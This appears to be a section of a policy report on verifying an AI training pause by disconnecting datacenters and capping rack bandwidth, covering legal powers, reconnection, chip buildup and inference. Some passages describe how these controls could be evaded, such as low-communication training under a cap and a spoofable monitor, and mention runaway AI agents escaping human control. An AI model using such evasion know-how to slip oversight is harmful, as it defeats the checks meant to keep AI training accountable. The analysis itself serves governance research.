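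*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a milder version, in which the operator replaces the fast cables between racks with copper ones that carry about 100 megabytes per second. According to the essay, this could be done securely with a year of preparation. A 1-terabyte update would take 2.8 hours to send. That would ruin ordinary training, but it would restrict low-communication training much less than a cap of 10 megabytes per second would.

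Losing the backend would hurt inference somewhat. Some systems use it to move a conversation's stored intermediate results (the KV cache), which can be large, between racks. Operators could probably rewrite their software to keep each conversation in a single rack. Otherwise, an agreement could allow small islands, each with a few racks joined by their own backend network. Bigger islands make inference easier but also make each group of chips more useful for training.

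The larger drawback is the amount of work, because someone has to go into every building with a significant number of AI chips. The owners also have to leave expensive networking equipment idle. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A needs declarations and retrofits for about 99% of the world's AI computing power, and that by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet. This is a serious objection to Plan A's full set of checks, but it applies less to removing cables, which requires access to all those buildings and no new technology.

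### Capping every rack or pod

Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the most detailed published calculation of a cap, based on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. For most of pretraining, Meta ran one copy of the model on each group of 128 H100 chips, so Scher and Thiergart set the pod size at 128 chips. A training step took 6.2 seconds and produced about 810 gigabytes of gradients, which works out to 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

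The estimate for inference starts from a published test in which 16 chips read 5,000 tokens of input per second. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 chips would read 40,000 tokens per second. Each token takes 17 bits to identify, because the model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so the pod needs 85 kilobytes per second of input. Generating text is slower than reading it and would need only about 17 kilobytes per second of output. Training thus requires about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

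If ordinary training were the only concern, almost any cap between those two numbers would do. To allow for low-communication training, they supposed that a developer could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each one to a hundredth of its size. They then looked for a cap that would still make training 100 times slower:

cap = gradient size / (compression × steps between exchanges × seconds per step × slowdown)

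= 810 GB / (100 × 100 × 6.2 × 100) ≈ 131 KB/s

Rounding this down gives 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 megabit per second. That is about 1.5 times the 85 kilobytes per second that inference needs, down from 1.5 million times.

Scher and Thiergart call the number an illustration. The two factors of 100 come from studies of much smaller models, one of which involved only fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and the two reductions may not fully multiply when combined. If new training methods cut the traffic needed by another factor of ten, the same cap would slow a run by a factor of ten instead of 100, and lowering the cap further would interfere with inference.

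They also considered a run that divides one very deep model among 128 pods, with each pod handling some of its layers. The pods would then exchange each token's intermediate results instead of gradients. Under the cap, this run could process about 12.5 tokens per second. Even if it were a hundred times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

With a cap this tight, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. The proposed solution is a physical switch with a slow setting of 1 megabit per second and a fast setting of around 400 gigabits per second. The operator may use the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours. Scher and Thiergart weren't sure how to accommodate images and video. They suggested limiting many pods to text while others handle larger files under closer supervision. They also suggested separate caps for incoming and outgoing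 data, so that a model limited to writing text could still read images.

A pod with capped traffic can still fine-tune a model that fits in its memory or pretrain a small one. Capping traffic also doesn't reveal which model is answering requests, so an agreement that permits some models and forbids others needs another way to tell them apart.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin took their traffic measurements, published in July 2026, to test such a limit on real chips. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. The chips in a server could exchange about 32 gigabytes per second, and the Ethernet link between the servers could carry 100 gigabits, or 12.5 gigabytes, per second. A small monitoring program on each server recorded how much data passed through.

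They ran two ordinary training jobs, which fine-tuned existing models across both servers. For inference, they tested text, images and five-second videos. To imitate a developer trying to train under the limit, they used DiLoCo, the best-known method of low-communication training. Each server trained its own copy of the model for 500 steps before merging its changes with the other's.

| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
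|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and a small Mixtral (3.7 billion) | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo training | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | Almost none, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text | Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | About 10 KB/s |
| Images | Stable Diffusion XL | Bursts of about 700 KB/s |
| Video | Wan 2.2 | Less than images, with longer gaps between bursts |

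Based on these results, they set the threshold at 1 megabyte per second. All the training exceeded it, and all three kinds of inference stayed below it except when the model was first loading. They also recommended an alert for any server that sends more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, because total volume is more reliable than momentary speed. That averages about 0.56 megabytes per second, so over an hour the alert is stricter than the threshold.

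DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its traffic spikes were still far above the threshold and triggered the alert immediately. This is good evidence that simple DiLoCo traffic looks different from inference traffic, but weaker evidence that a hard cap would stop it. At 1 megabyte per second, sending 10 terabytes would take almost four months, but sending 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours, so the cap would have delayed this DiLoCo run by about a day.

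A cap would slow a frontier model much more, because updates grow with the model. A trillion-weight model is 125 times as large as the one in the test, so the same number of exchanges at the same precision would take almost five months. A cap can therefore make frontier training impractical while only inconveniencing ordinary research on small models.

Image generation, however, could exceed the threshold of 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin requested one image every two seconds, from at most four chips, and the bursts of traffic already reached 70% of the threshold. If a rack with 72 chips made images at the same rate per chip and the bursts coincided, they would reach at least 12 megabytes per second. A single threshold of 1 megabyte per second therefore couldn't apply to every rack, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adjusting limits to what each cluster serves.

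The paper lists many limitations. Production systems have many more chips and much faster connections than the test setup, and they divide large models in several ways at once. The tests left out reinforcement learning, the short experiments that take up much of a developer's computing power, and methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and didn't cover every network connection on the servers. The researchers also chose the threshold partly by looking at the graphs.

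They also call the prototype "trivially spoofable", because the developer whose traffic it measures controls both the software and the machine it runs on. But installing this kind of software monitor takes only a few person-weeks of engineering work and costs almost nothing. They think a company could adopt it voluntarily at first, with outside enforcement later.

Hardware limits should be harder to tamper with. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering firm, built a prototype that uses data processing units, small computers that handle network traffic, to limit the traffic of each tray of chips in a rack. Amodo showed that hardware can enforce a cap, and the Azure tests gave some evidence about where to set it.

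### Choosing a number

The published caps are hard to compare because some are in bits and others in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a limit of 10 megabits per second is 1.25 megabytes per second. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is inconsistent about its tightest cap, which it calculates in kilobytes but lists in a table in kilobits, which would make the cap eight times stricter. The table below gives all caps in megabytes per second and uses the kilobyte figure for that one.

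The table also includes a cap from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the AI verification company Lucid Computing. The last column shows how long one capped unit would take to send a 1-terabyte update.

| Proposal | What the cap applies to | Cap (MB/s) | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, bandwidth limiter | One rack, about 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 | 116 days |
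| Scher and Thiergart | A pod of 128 H100s | 0.125 | 93 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, suggested default | One node | 0.125–1.25 | 9–93 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, hard limit | One node (two chips in their test) | 1 | 12 days |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, copper cables | The connection between racks | 100 | 2.8 hours |
| Lucid Computing | A pod of 72 chips | 125 | 2.2 hours |

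The loosest cap is 1,250 times the tightest. Much of the disagreement is about how much bandwidth inference needs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates about 20 kilobytes per second of input per rack by dividing the 480 trillion tokens of text that Google's models processed in a month among all of Google's roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. But many of those chips were presumably training models, doing other work or idle, so a rack that is busy serving users must need more than this average.

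Scher and Thiergart's estimate is low for a different reason. They assume about 310 tokens per second per chip, from a test on 2024 hardware, whereas Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 10,000, about 32 times as many. The totals, 85 kilobytes and 1.4 megabytes per second, differ by a factor of only about 16, mainly because Scher and Thiergart's pod has 128 chips and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rack has 72. As chips and software improve, each rack can answer more requests. A cap that was generous when negotiators chose it can start to limit inference a year or two later, so an agreement would need a way to revise it.

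Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for a full rack, 1.4 megabytes per second, is slightly above both their hard limit and the top of their default range. This mismatch isn't fatal, because the hard limit suited two-chip servers and the rack estimate assumes very high throughput. But their threshold would need to change for a 72-chip rack.

Lucid Computing bases its traffic limit on the most that a rack could plausibly need. For a model with 6 trillion weights, it calculates that a 72-chip rack can read at most about 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes of text per token, that is 1.8 megabytes per second, or 5 to 6 with a generous allowance for encryption and formatting. Requests with many images could require 30 to 60 megabytes per second. Output is smaller, at 1 to 2 megabytes per second for text and about 10 for embeddings, the long lists of numbers that search software uses to compare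 documents. Lucid roughly doubles the worst case to get a limit of 125 megabytes per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. These figures are a starting point at best, because an AI research tool produced the analysis and Lucid hadn't yet built the system or tried to attack it.

Such a loose cap would be a poor choice by itself. Lucid can use one because its design is aimed at models too big to train inside one pod, about ten times as large as those the pods serve, and because it adds other obstacles to communication between pods. Lucid notes that the slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so raising the cap tenfold would cut every estimated slowdown to a tenth.

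For racks that serve only text on current hardware, 10 megabytes per second looks like a reasonable starting point. It's about seven times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate and almost twice Lucid's. Sending a trillion-weight update would still take more than a day. Racks that handle many images need a looser cap, and it makes sense to keep them few and watch them more closely.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that the verifier start with a default limit and that any developer who wants a higher one demonstrate the need for it. The burden of proof belongs with the developer, because every developer has a reason to ask for a higher limit, whether or not it intends to train. A limit that is too low is also easier to notice than one that is too high, because users will soon complain about slow answers, while nobody will complain about extra capacity.

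## Carrying out the disconnection and reversing it

Once an agreement names the links to cut, the steps are roughly these, in order: list every fiber and carrier that enters each site, issue a legal order or get the owners' consent, save the running work, withdraw the routes in software, unplug or seal the physical connections, confirm that the sites can't reach each other, and plan how to restore everything later. Switching off the links is the quick part. In 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected all its datacenters from each other within minutes, and its services were down for more than five hours.

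### The Facebook outage of October 4, 2021

Facebook's backbone was the private network that joined its datacenters over tens of thousands of miles of fiber. Facebook (2021) reported that during routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to check the backbone's available capacity, but it took down every connection instead. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug kept it from doing so.

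The datacenters kept running, but users couldn't reach them. A user's request normally went to a small Facebook facility nearby and then over the backbone to a large datacenter. The small facilities also held the servers that translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If one of these servers lost contact with the datacenters, it automatically stopped announcing its own route to other networks, because losing contact usually meant a local fault. This time all the servers stopped at once, so computers outside Facebook's network could no longer look up its addresses.

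In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx of the network company Cloudflare describe the outage as seen from outside Facebook. They saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and facebook.com stopped working about ten minutes later. It came back at 21:20.

Facebook's engineers spent much of that time getting to the equipment. They couldn't log in remotely because their separate emergency network was down too, and many of their internal tools no longer worked. The company had to send people to the datacenters, where its own security slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even in person.

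Engineers also brought the load back gradually, because power use at individual datacenters had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They had practiced for this in "storm" drills, in which they took a datacenter or a whole region offline, but they had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone.

The outage is good evidence that an operator can cut its own links between sites in minutes using software alone. It also shows what a deliberate cut has to avoid. A company whose users' requests cross the backbone can't cut all of it and keep serving them, so it should cut the links between sites with AI chips and keep the links to the small facilities where requests arrive. Engineers also have to find any automatic safeguards that would respond to the cut as if it were a fault, and make sure the emergency network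 doesn't depend on the links they are about to disconnect.

### Who controls the links

Governments probably couldn't draw up the list of links in a hurry. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organization RAND ran with current and former US officials and policy analysts. The players responded to an imaginary cyberattack that turned out to be the work of runaway AI agents. They thought isolating potentially compromised datacenters made sense whoever was behind the attack. But they didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, and they doubted the government could shut down selected systems without help from the companies that own them. They were mostly discussing robots, vehicles and utilities, but the same problem would arise with fiber.

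The quick way to list the datacenters' network links is to ask each operator for its network inventory, which might take a day or two. The slower way is for inspectors to trace every cable from the room where it enters the building and check the results against carriers' contracts and bills. The list would need to include unused fibers, because an operator could start using them later.

Who can disconnect a link depends on how the AI company gets it. Some companies own their fiber. Others lease "dark" fiber from a carrier and attach their own equipment, so the carrier may not know what the fiber carries or be able to switch it off remotely. Still others buy a finished connection, which the carrier can switch off from its control room. The list therefore has to record who can disconnect each link as well as where it goes.

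Many links also pass through shared exchange buildings, where hundreds of networks may connect to each other. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) cites an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 went through a group of datacenters in Loudoun County, Virginia. To stop one training run, the operator of an exchange building should disconnect only the cables that join the two AI sites, rather than shut down the whole building. Large companies also run private fiber that bypasses these buildings, so the buildings' records wouldn't show every link.

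There are few enough fibers to unplug by hand. If a pair of fibers carries about 40 terabits per second, a reasonable figure for current equipment, Meta's link of 16 petabits per second between two regions needs 400 pairs. At one minute per pair, a technician could unplug them all at one end in about seven hours.

Removing the backend network inside a site, as Plan A requires, is a much bigger job. The largest site in the six-site example has 6,000 racks. If each rack has 72 backend cables, one per chip, technicians must unplug 432,000 cables. At the same pace, 100 technicians would need nine eight-hour shifts. Turning off the backend switches would be far quicker, but it could be undone just as quickly.

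### Separating AI traffic from other traffic

Links between datacenters often carry much more than AI training traffic. A cloud company's customers may include banks that keep synchronized copies of their records in two cities, hospitals that store backups far away, and payment processors that have to keep working if one site loses power. Cutting off all traffic would put these services at risk for no added benefit.

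Disconnection is easiest when only the AI cluster uses a fiber, because technicians can unplug it. Microsoft's dedicated AI network may come close to this case. If customers share a fiber but their data travels on different wavelengths of light, the operator can turn off only the wavelengths that serve the AI cluster.

AI traffic is harder to separate where it shares wavelengths and routers with other traffic, as it probably does in parts of Google's network. The quick solution is to program the routers to limit traffic by destination, which doesn't disturb other customers but relies on the operator to label its machines honestly. The slower solution is to move the other customers onto separate equipment and then physically disconnect the AI clusters.

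The work needed to disconnect a site depends on its design. Cankaya explains that some datacenters have separate networks for communication between chips, for storage and for general traffic, while others combine some of these on shared switches. Physical separation gives a verifier more confidence, because a cable's location is harder to fake than the address on a piece of data. Companies that expect to take part in a pause could build new sites with physically separate networks, which would cost much less than rewiring working ones.

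### Legal authority for a cut

The fastest legal route is for companies to consent. A company can switch off its own fiber as long as it keeps its promises to customers, and AI companies that want to slow down together could agree to do so. They would probably want the government's approval, because an agreement among competitors to limit output may raise antitrust problems. A longer pause would need a law or a treaty, because companies can withdraw their consent.

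If a company refused to disconnect its datacenters, the US government might turn to section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (*Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* in the U.S. Code). It allows the president to close "any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed, or to put the facility under government control. The president must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. A national emergency is enough for radio, but fiber presumably counts as wire because the Act defines wire communication to include cables.

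The power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can end it sooner by a concurrent resolution, although the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* casts doubt on legislative vetoes of that kind. The owner is entitled to fair compensation if the government uses or controls a facility, but the text doesn't clearly provide for any if the government closes it. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000 under the section itself, a trivial sum for the owner of a gigawatt datacenter. The threat of up to a year in prison for its executives might be a stronger deterrent.

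This law fits an emergency much better than a negotiated pause. To use it to carry out an agreement with China, the president would have to proclaim a threat of war while cooperating with the most likely opponent in that war.

It is unclear how far section 706 reaches. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, said that it "has not been directly applied to the internet", according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. Opderbeck (2013) recounts in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* that a Senate committee concluded in 2010 that the president could use section 706 to shut down a network, but the committee then qualified that conclusion.

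The courts might not settle the question quickly. Matthew Conaty's paper for CERL, *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, points out that the Act never defines "war" and that most of the relevant cases are over a century old. In 1919 the Supreme Court held that it couldn't review whether the president had abused a similar power over telephone lines. Conaty worries that a president could exploit this to silence critics, possibly by slowing the datacenters that host their websites. Any law written for an AI pause should therefore be much narrower, naming the links it covers, setting an end date and granting a right of appeal.

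The power to close "any facility" seems broad enough to cover private links between AI datacenters. Capping a link's traffic is different from closing it, though, and might count as government control, which requires compensation. Another part of section 706 lets the president give some communications priority during a war, but only on networks run by a "carrier", and a company that moves its own data over its own fiber may not be one.

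The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over AI models on the European market, but it wasn't written to control fiber links, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. An order to disconnect would probably have to come from a national government under its own telecommunications law, so a cut across Europe could require many separate orders.

China's government has clearer powers and more practice. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, lets the government temporarily limit network communications in particular areas during major security incidents, with the State Council's approval. The main carriers are state-owned, and the government cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months from July 2009. That shutdown affected public access, so it doesn't show how the law would apply to private links between AI datacenters. But a company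 there would probably find it harder to refuse an order to disconnect.

A government with the legal power to cut the links still has to decide when to use it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human control should trigger an emergency response. An agreement could speed up the decision by listing the events that trigger a cut and naming the official who orders it.

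### Saving the work and cutting the links

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to continue the run. With common settings, a checkpoint takes around 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-weight model. A single 400-gigabit link could carry that in under five minutes.

In a planned cut, the operator finishes the current step, saves a checkpoint and reduces the load on the chips gradually. The gradual reduction matters because a stalled run at a site as large as Abilene could cut power use by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, far more than the drops that worried Facebook. In an emergency, the operator can cut the links immediately and resume from the last checkpoint later. Losing an hour's work sets a 90-day run back by less than 0.05%, so saving the work isn't a good reason to delay an urgent cut.

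Checkpoints also make the run easier to resume at a single site. The agreement has to specify whether the developer may do that and who may keep copies of the checkpoints.

Next, engineers withdraw the routes between the AI sites, which takes minutes, so that the routers no longer have a path from one site to another. Networks often have systems that undo such sudden changes or find another path, so engineers have to turn these off for the affected routes. They should start with one pair of sites, check that users can still get answers, and then continue with the rest.

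Technicians then unplug the fibers at both ends. For more assurance, they can remove the transceivers, the small devices that turn electrical signals into light, and store them where neither the operator nor the verifier can reach them without the other. Digging up or severing the cable would be a mistake, because other customers may use fibers in the same cable and repairs could take days.

To confirm the cut, the operator and the verifier try to send test data between every pair of sites, including over the public internet, and check that traffic on the disconnected ports has stopped. Seals, network taps and repeat inspections are then needed to confirm that nobody has reconnected the ports.

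RAND's work on a much larger shutdown suggests that cutting the links between datacenters is feasible. Vermeer studied whether the United States could shut down the global internet to contain a runaway AI, and concluded that physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and traffic would be rerouted around the cuts. Vermeer left out local measures such as isolating particular datacenters, but most of these obstacles are smaller for a cut between known sites with a few owners. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdles to datacenter-level restrictions, which include limits on the connections between chips. A determined operator might still find ways around a cut.

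### Reconnecting the sites

A cut leaves the chips, buildings and power supply intact, so training across sites can resume soon after the links come back. The times below are rough estimates for an operator with trained staff, spare parts and permission to enter its buildings.

| Method | Time to disconnect | Time to reconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw routes in software | Minutes | Minutes |
| Unplug fibers at both ends | Hours to a day | Hours to a day |
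| Remove transceivers and store them elsewhere | One to two days | Several days |
| Remove the backend cables inside a large site | One to two weeks | Several weeks |

Even the slowest method to reverse for cutting the links between sites barely delays a party that decides to break the agreement. If reconnecting takes five days, a 90-day training run finishes after 95 days. Physical removal is useful mainly because reconnecting then requires people, parts and visits that a verifier has a chance to notice. A software change is much harder to detect.

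The restoration plan should specify who can authorize reconnection and in what order. Backups and customers' data should come first, one pair of sites at a time, and training last. The plan should also include an exception for disasters, such as a fire that forces a site to move its customers' data elsewhere. Facebook's security measures slowed its recovery, but the company considered the better protection worth the delay. In a pause, some of that slowness is useful, provided authorized engineers can still get in quickly.

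### Chips and algorithms that build up during a pause

By the time the links come back, developers may have many more chips. If the developer in the six-site example increased its computing capacity about fourfold a year, as OpenAI has, it would go from 2 million H100-equivalents to 8 million during a one-year cut. Once reconnected, it could finish the original 90-day run in about 23 days. After a two-year cut, it would have 32 million and need less than six days.

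In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this kind of buildup could make a pause unstable. Davidson compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood, where the fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Plan A holds back software progress from about 2030 while the world's stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. In 2040, an explosion that would have lasted a year without the added chips could be over in less than a day.

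Algorithms also build up under Plan A, where companies publish their research and an international body decides which methods are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. Davidson expects this to make everyone nervous, because a single secret project might get far ahead within a week, and a government that feared this would be tempted to move first.

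The same estimate gives smaller speedups for a shorter cut between sites. With fourfold annual growth in chips, an intelligence explosion would be about 2.6 times as fast after one year and about 7 times as fast after two. Most of those chips would have arrived without a pause too, but developers would have used them as they came, and everyone else would have seen the stronger models appear step by step. Keeping inference running also adds to the buildup, because companies keep earning money they can spend on chips.

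The AI Futures Project knew about the problem because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. Part of its answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", as the blogger Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Each country places most of its datacenters where the other can destroy them, and its chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded permission from the other country. A reply to a reader on the LessWrong copy of Zvi's post, apparently from the plan's team, adds that a secret project would have a hard time staying undetected.

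The threat of mutual destruction deters cheating only if each government believes the other would carry it out, and Davidson doubts that either would. If the United States cheated and China found out, China could expect that destroying the American datacenters would lead to the loss of its own, along with much of its economy. The United States might also have already copied its new models elsewhere, so racing to catch up could look like the better choice. Detection and destruction might also take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones.

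Davidson would rather start by banning new chips and chip factories, letting AI improve slowly through better software. One drawback is that larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller ones that reason in ways people can't follow. Another is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but argues that it's easier to add chips later than to persuade anyone to destroy them.

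Barnett and colleagues describe a similar ban on chip production. They think rival countries could easily check compliance, because the most advanced chips are made mostly in a few dozen large, fragile factories. Combining such a ban with a network cut would address most of the hardware buildup, but it would also set the whole chip industry against an otherwise fairly cheap measure. Without the ban, a network cut is better suited to a pause of months than of years. At recent growth rates, a developer would have only twice as many chips after a six-month cut as it had at the start.

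## Keeping inference running after the cut

Existing models could keep serving users after a cut between sites, because one site can normally handle a request from start to finish. The operator would have to keep the connections that carry account data and find another way to deliver new models. Removing the backend network and capping each rack's bandwidth would disrupt inference more. Many large AI services now process a question on one group of chips and generate the answer on another, and a long conversation can require moving gigabytes between the two groups.

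### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find a bug. In a typical large service, the request goes through these steps:

1. It crosses the public internet to one of the company's small facilities, which picks a datacenter and passes the request on, possibly over the company's private backbone.
2. Software checks the programmer's account and fetches the earlier conversation from a database. If the database is at another site, this uses an inter-site link.
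3. The frontend network delivers the text to a group of chips, which reads all of it at once. Engineers call this stage prefill. It produces the KV cache, which lets the model continue without rereading everything.
4. Another group of chips generates the answer one token at a time, a stage that engineers call decode. If that group is in a different rack, the KV cache travels there over the backend network.
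5. The answer returns to the programmer over the frontend network and the internet.
6. If the model wants to run a test or search the web, a separate program does so and sends back the result as new input. The chips then read and write again, often dozens of times.
7. Software saves the conversation, which may use an inter-site link again.

A cut between sites therefore mainly affects the database traffic, and removing the backend mainly affects the transfer of the KV cache.

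### Keeping each conversation in one rack

Prefill needs a lot of computation, while decode is limited mostly by memory speed, so operators use their chips more efficiently by running the two on separate chips. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes this split as standard for large services.

The KV cache is much bigger than the text it comes from. For the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, a 64,000-token conversation has a KV cache of about 21 gigabytes (Yoon and Yu, *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, 2026). Coding agents often have conversations this long. In a set of 4,300 coding sessions, excluding steps too long for that Llama model, the median step had 66,700 tokens of context, of which only 1,100 were new. Agents' share of use is also growing. On OpenRouter, a platform that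 passes requests to many companies' models, agents sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*).

Chips can send 21 gigabytes to another rack in under a second with the backend in place, but the same transfer would take 35 minutes under a cap of 10 megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't include KV caching in their four-chip tests, so the low traffic they measured for text doesn't apply to a service that splits prefill and decode between racks.

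The simplest remedy is to run prefill and decode in the same rack. Moonshot runs each copy of its trillion-weight model on eight chips, so a 72-chip rack could hold nine copies, some for prefill and some for decode. The KV cache would then travel over the rack's internal connections, which the cap doesn't limit.

The operator also has to send each new message to the rack that already holds the conversation. Many services don't do this today, because they send work to whichever chips are least busy. In production data from the Chinese company Alibaba, the least busy decode group changed in 42% of successive five-minute periods. Even in Yoon and Yu's model of a service that keeps each conversation in one place, the KV cache was no longer in memory for 7.6% of turns.

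In those cases the new rack can reread the text instead of waiting for the KV cache. The text of a 64,000-token conversation is about 260 kilobytes, which passes through the cap in a fraction of a second. Moonshot's model takes 7.4 seconds to read 128,000 tokens on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Its KV cache for a conversation that long is unusually compact, at about 2.4 gigabytes, but would still take four minutes to send through the cap. Rereading uses extra computing power, and a user would notice a pause of several seconds, but the service would keep working.

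A cut between sites would end one newer way of serving models. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes reading long requests (prefill) at one datacenter and sending the resulting KV cache to another, which writes the answers. In its case study, 32 fast chips send an average of 13 gigabits per second to 64 slower ones. The paper calculates, from measured reading times, that this arrangement handles 54% more requests than 96 of the slower chips at one site. The faster chips cost more, though, so the gain for the same money is only about 15%. Most operators could tolerate losing that gain, but a site full of chips designed only for prefill couldn't answer requests alone.

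### Loading weights and delivering new models

A rack has to load the model's weights each time it starts up, before it can run inference. If only the links between sites are cut, it can load them at full speed from storage at its own site. If the rack's own connection is capped at 10 megabytes per second, loading a trillion-weight model takes 28 hours, which is about 4% of the rack's time if it restarts once a month. Under Lucid Computing's looser cap of 125 megabytes per second, a model with 6 trillion weights would still take 13 hours to load. Lucid's reference rack has only 4 terabytes of fast storage, so it couldn't keep a 6-terabyte copy of the weights there for the next restart.

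Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest several remedies. The verifier could judge total traffic over a long period, or allow occasional bursts above the cap. Or the developer could first put the weights on a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check that the agreement allows the model, then send the weights to the racks at high speed. The last option seems best because it doesn't require a general exception to the cap.

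The fast channel could also be physically one-way. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes datacenters built around data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. The design is mainly meant to protect models from theft by foreign governments, but a diode would also let approved weights into a rack without giving the rack a fast way to send anything out. RAND thinks such datacenters could be built with proven technology and recommends starting detailed design and prototyping. It warns that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. Adding one-way channels to an existing datacenter would take less work than building RAND's whole design, but it would still need engineering and testing.

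A 400-gigabit-per-second channel could deliver a 1-terabyte model in 20 seconds at best. One such channel would take about 33 hours to load all 6,000 racks in turn at the largest site in the six-site example, and ten channels would take a little over three hours. A fast incoming channel that accepted any file would weaken the cap, so the file check on the trusted server is as important as the diode.

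New models also have to reach each site. After a cut, a courier could carry them, since a trillion-weight model fits on a single storage drive. Staff at each end would compute a digital fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the file. The whole process might take a day or two, which is acceptable while frontier training is paused and new models are rare. Urgent fixes are usually smaller. An updated 1-gigabyte safety filter could reach a rack through the 10-megabyte-per-second cap in less than two minutes if someone is available to approve it.

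### When a site or a database fails

Users reach AI services over the public internet, so if one site fails, a company can direct them to another without a private link between the sites. The KV caches at the failed site are lost, but the other site can rebuild them if it has the text of the conversations.

Spare capacity matters more. Suppose the six-site developer uses half of the chips at each site to serve users. If the largest site fails, the other five need another 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 3,000 racks, to serve its users. They have 700,000 that aren't serving users, which is more than enough, especially if the cut has left many chips idle. But each extra rack needs the model in memory. Loading it through the cap would take 28 hours, far too long during an outage. With one fast channel at each site and the racks divided evenly, loading would still take a little over three hours.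 The developer should therefore keep the model loaded on enough spare racks at all times.

The database is easier to overlook. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes a central system behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers. One main database handled all writes and continuously sent updates to nearly 50 copies in several regions, which handled read requests. OpenAI sent the most critical requests to the copies so that they could continue if the main database failed, but nothing could be written until a standby took over.

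Cutting a region off from the main database would have much the same effect. People there might still see existing data, but the service couldn't record changes, and the local copy would become outdated. OpenAI was moving data that changes often to other systems, so it isn't clear which features would fail. The database runs in Microsoft's cloud, and its traffic may not use the links between AI clusters. Engineers would have to trace these connections before the cut and keep them open, setting separate traffic limits for any that share fiber with AI clusters.

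### Racks that do nothing but inference

Lucid Computing's design adds a stricter requirement to the cap. Each pod must become a "pure inference appliance", which only accepts requests to the model and returns the model's output. It can't browse the web, run a user's code or open a customer's files.

The coding agent from the earlier example could still use tools. To run a test, the model writes a short, structured description of the action as part of its normal output. A program on an ordinary computer outside the pod reads the description, runs the test and submits the result as a new request. The pod never connects to the internet. For many products this would change little, because their tools already run outside the model's racks.

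Lucid expects text generation, classification, search ranking and embeddings to adapt easily, particularly at companies that already use standard serving software. Services that add a small set of custom weights for each customer should often work too. Research is much harder to fit into such pods, because researchers install new software, debug running programs and write their own low-level code for the chips. Services that read directly from a company's data stores or run tools inside the pod would also need substantial changes. Some of this work could move to machines outside the pods, but full training and fine-tuning would no longer fit.

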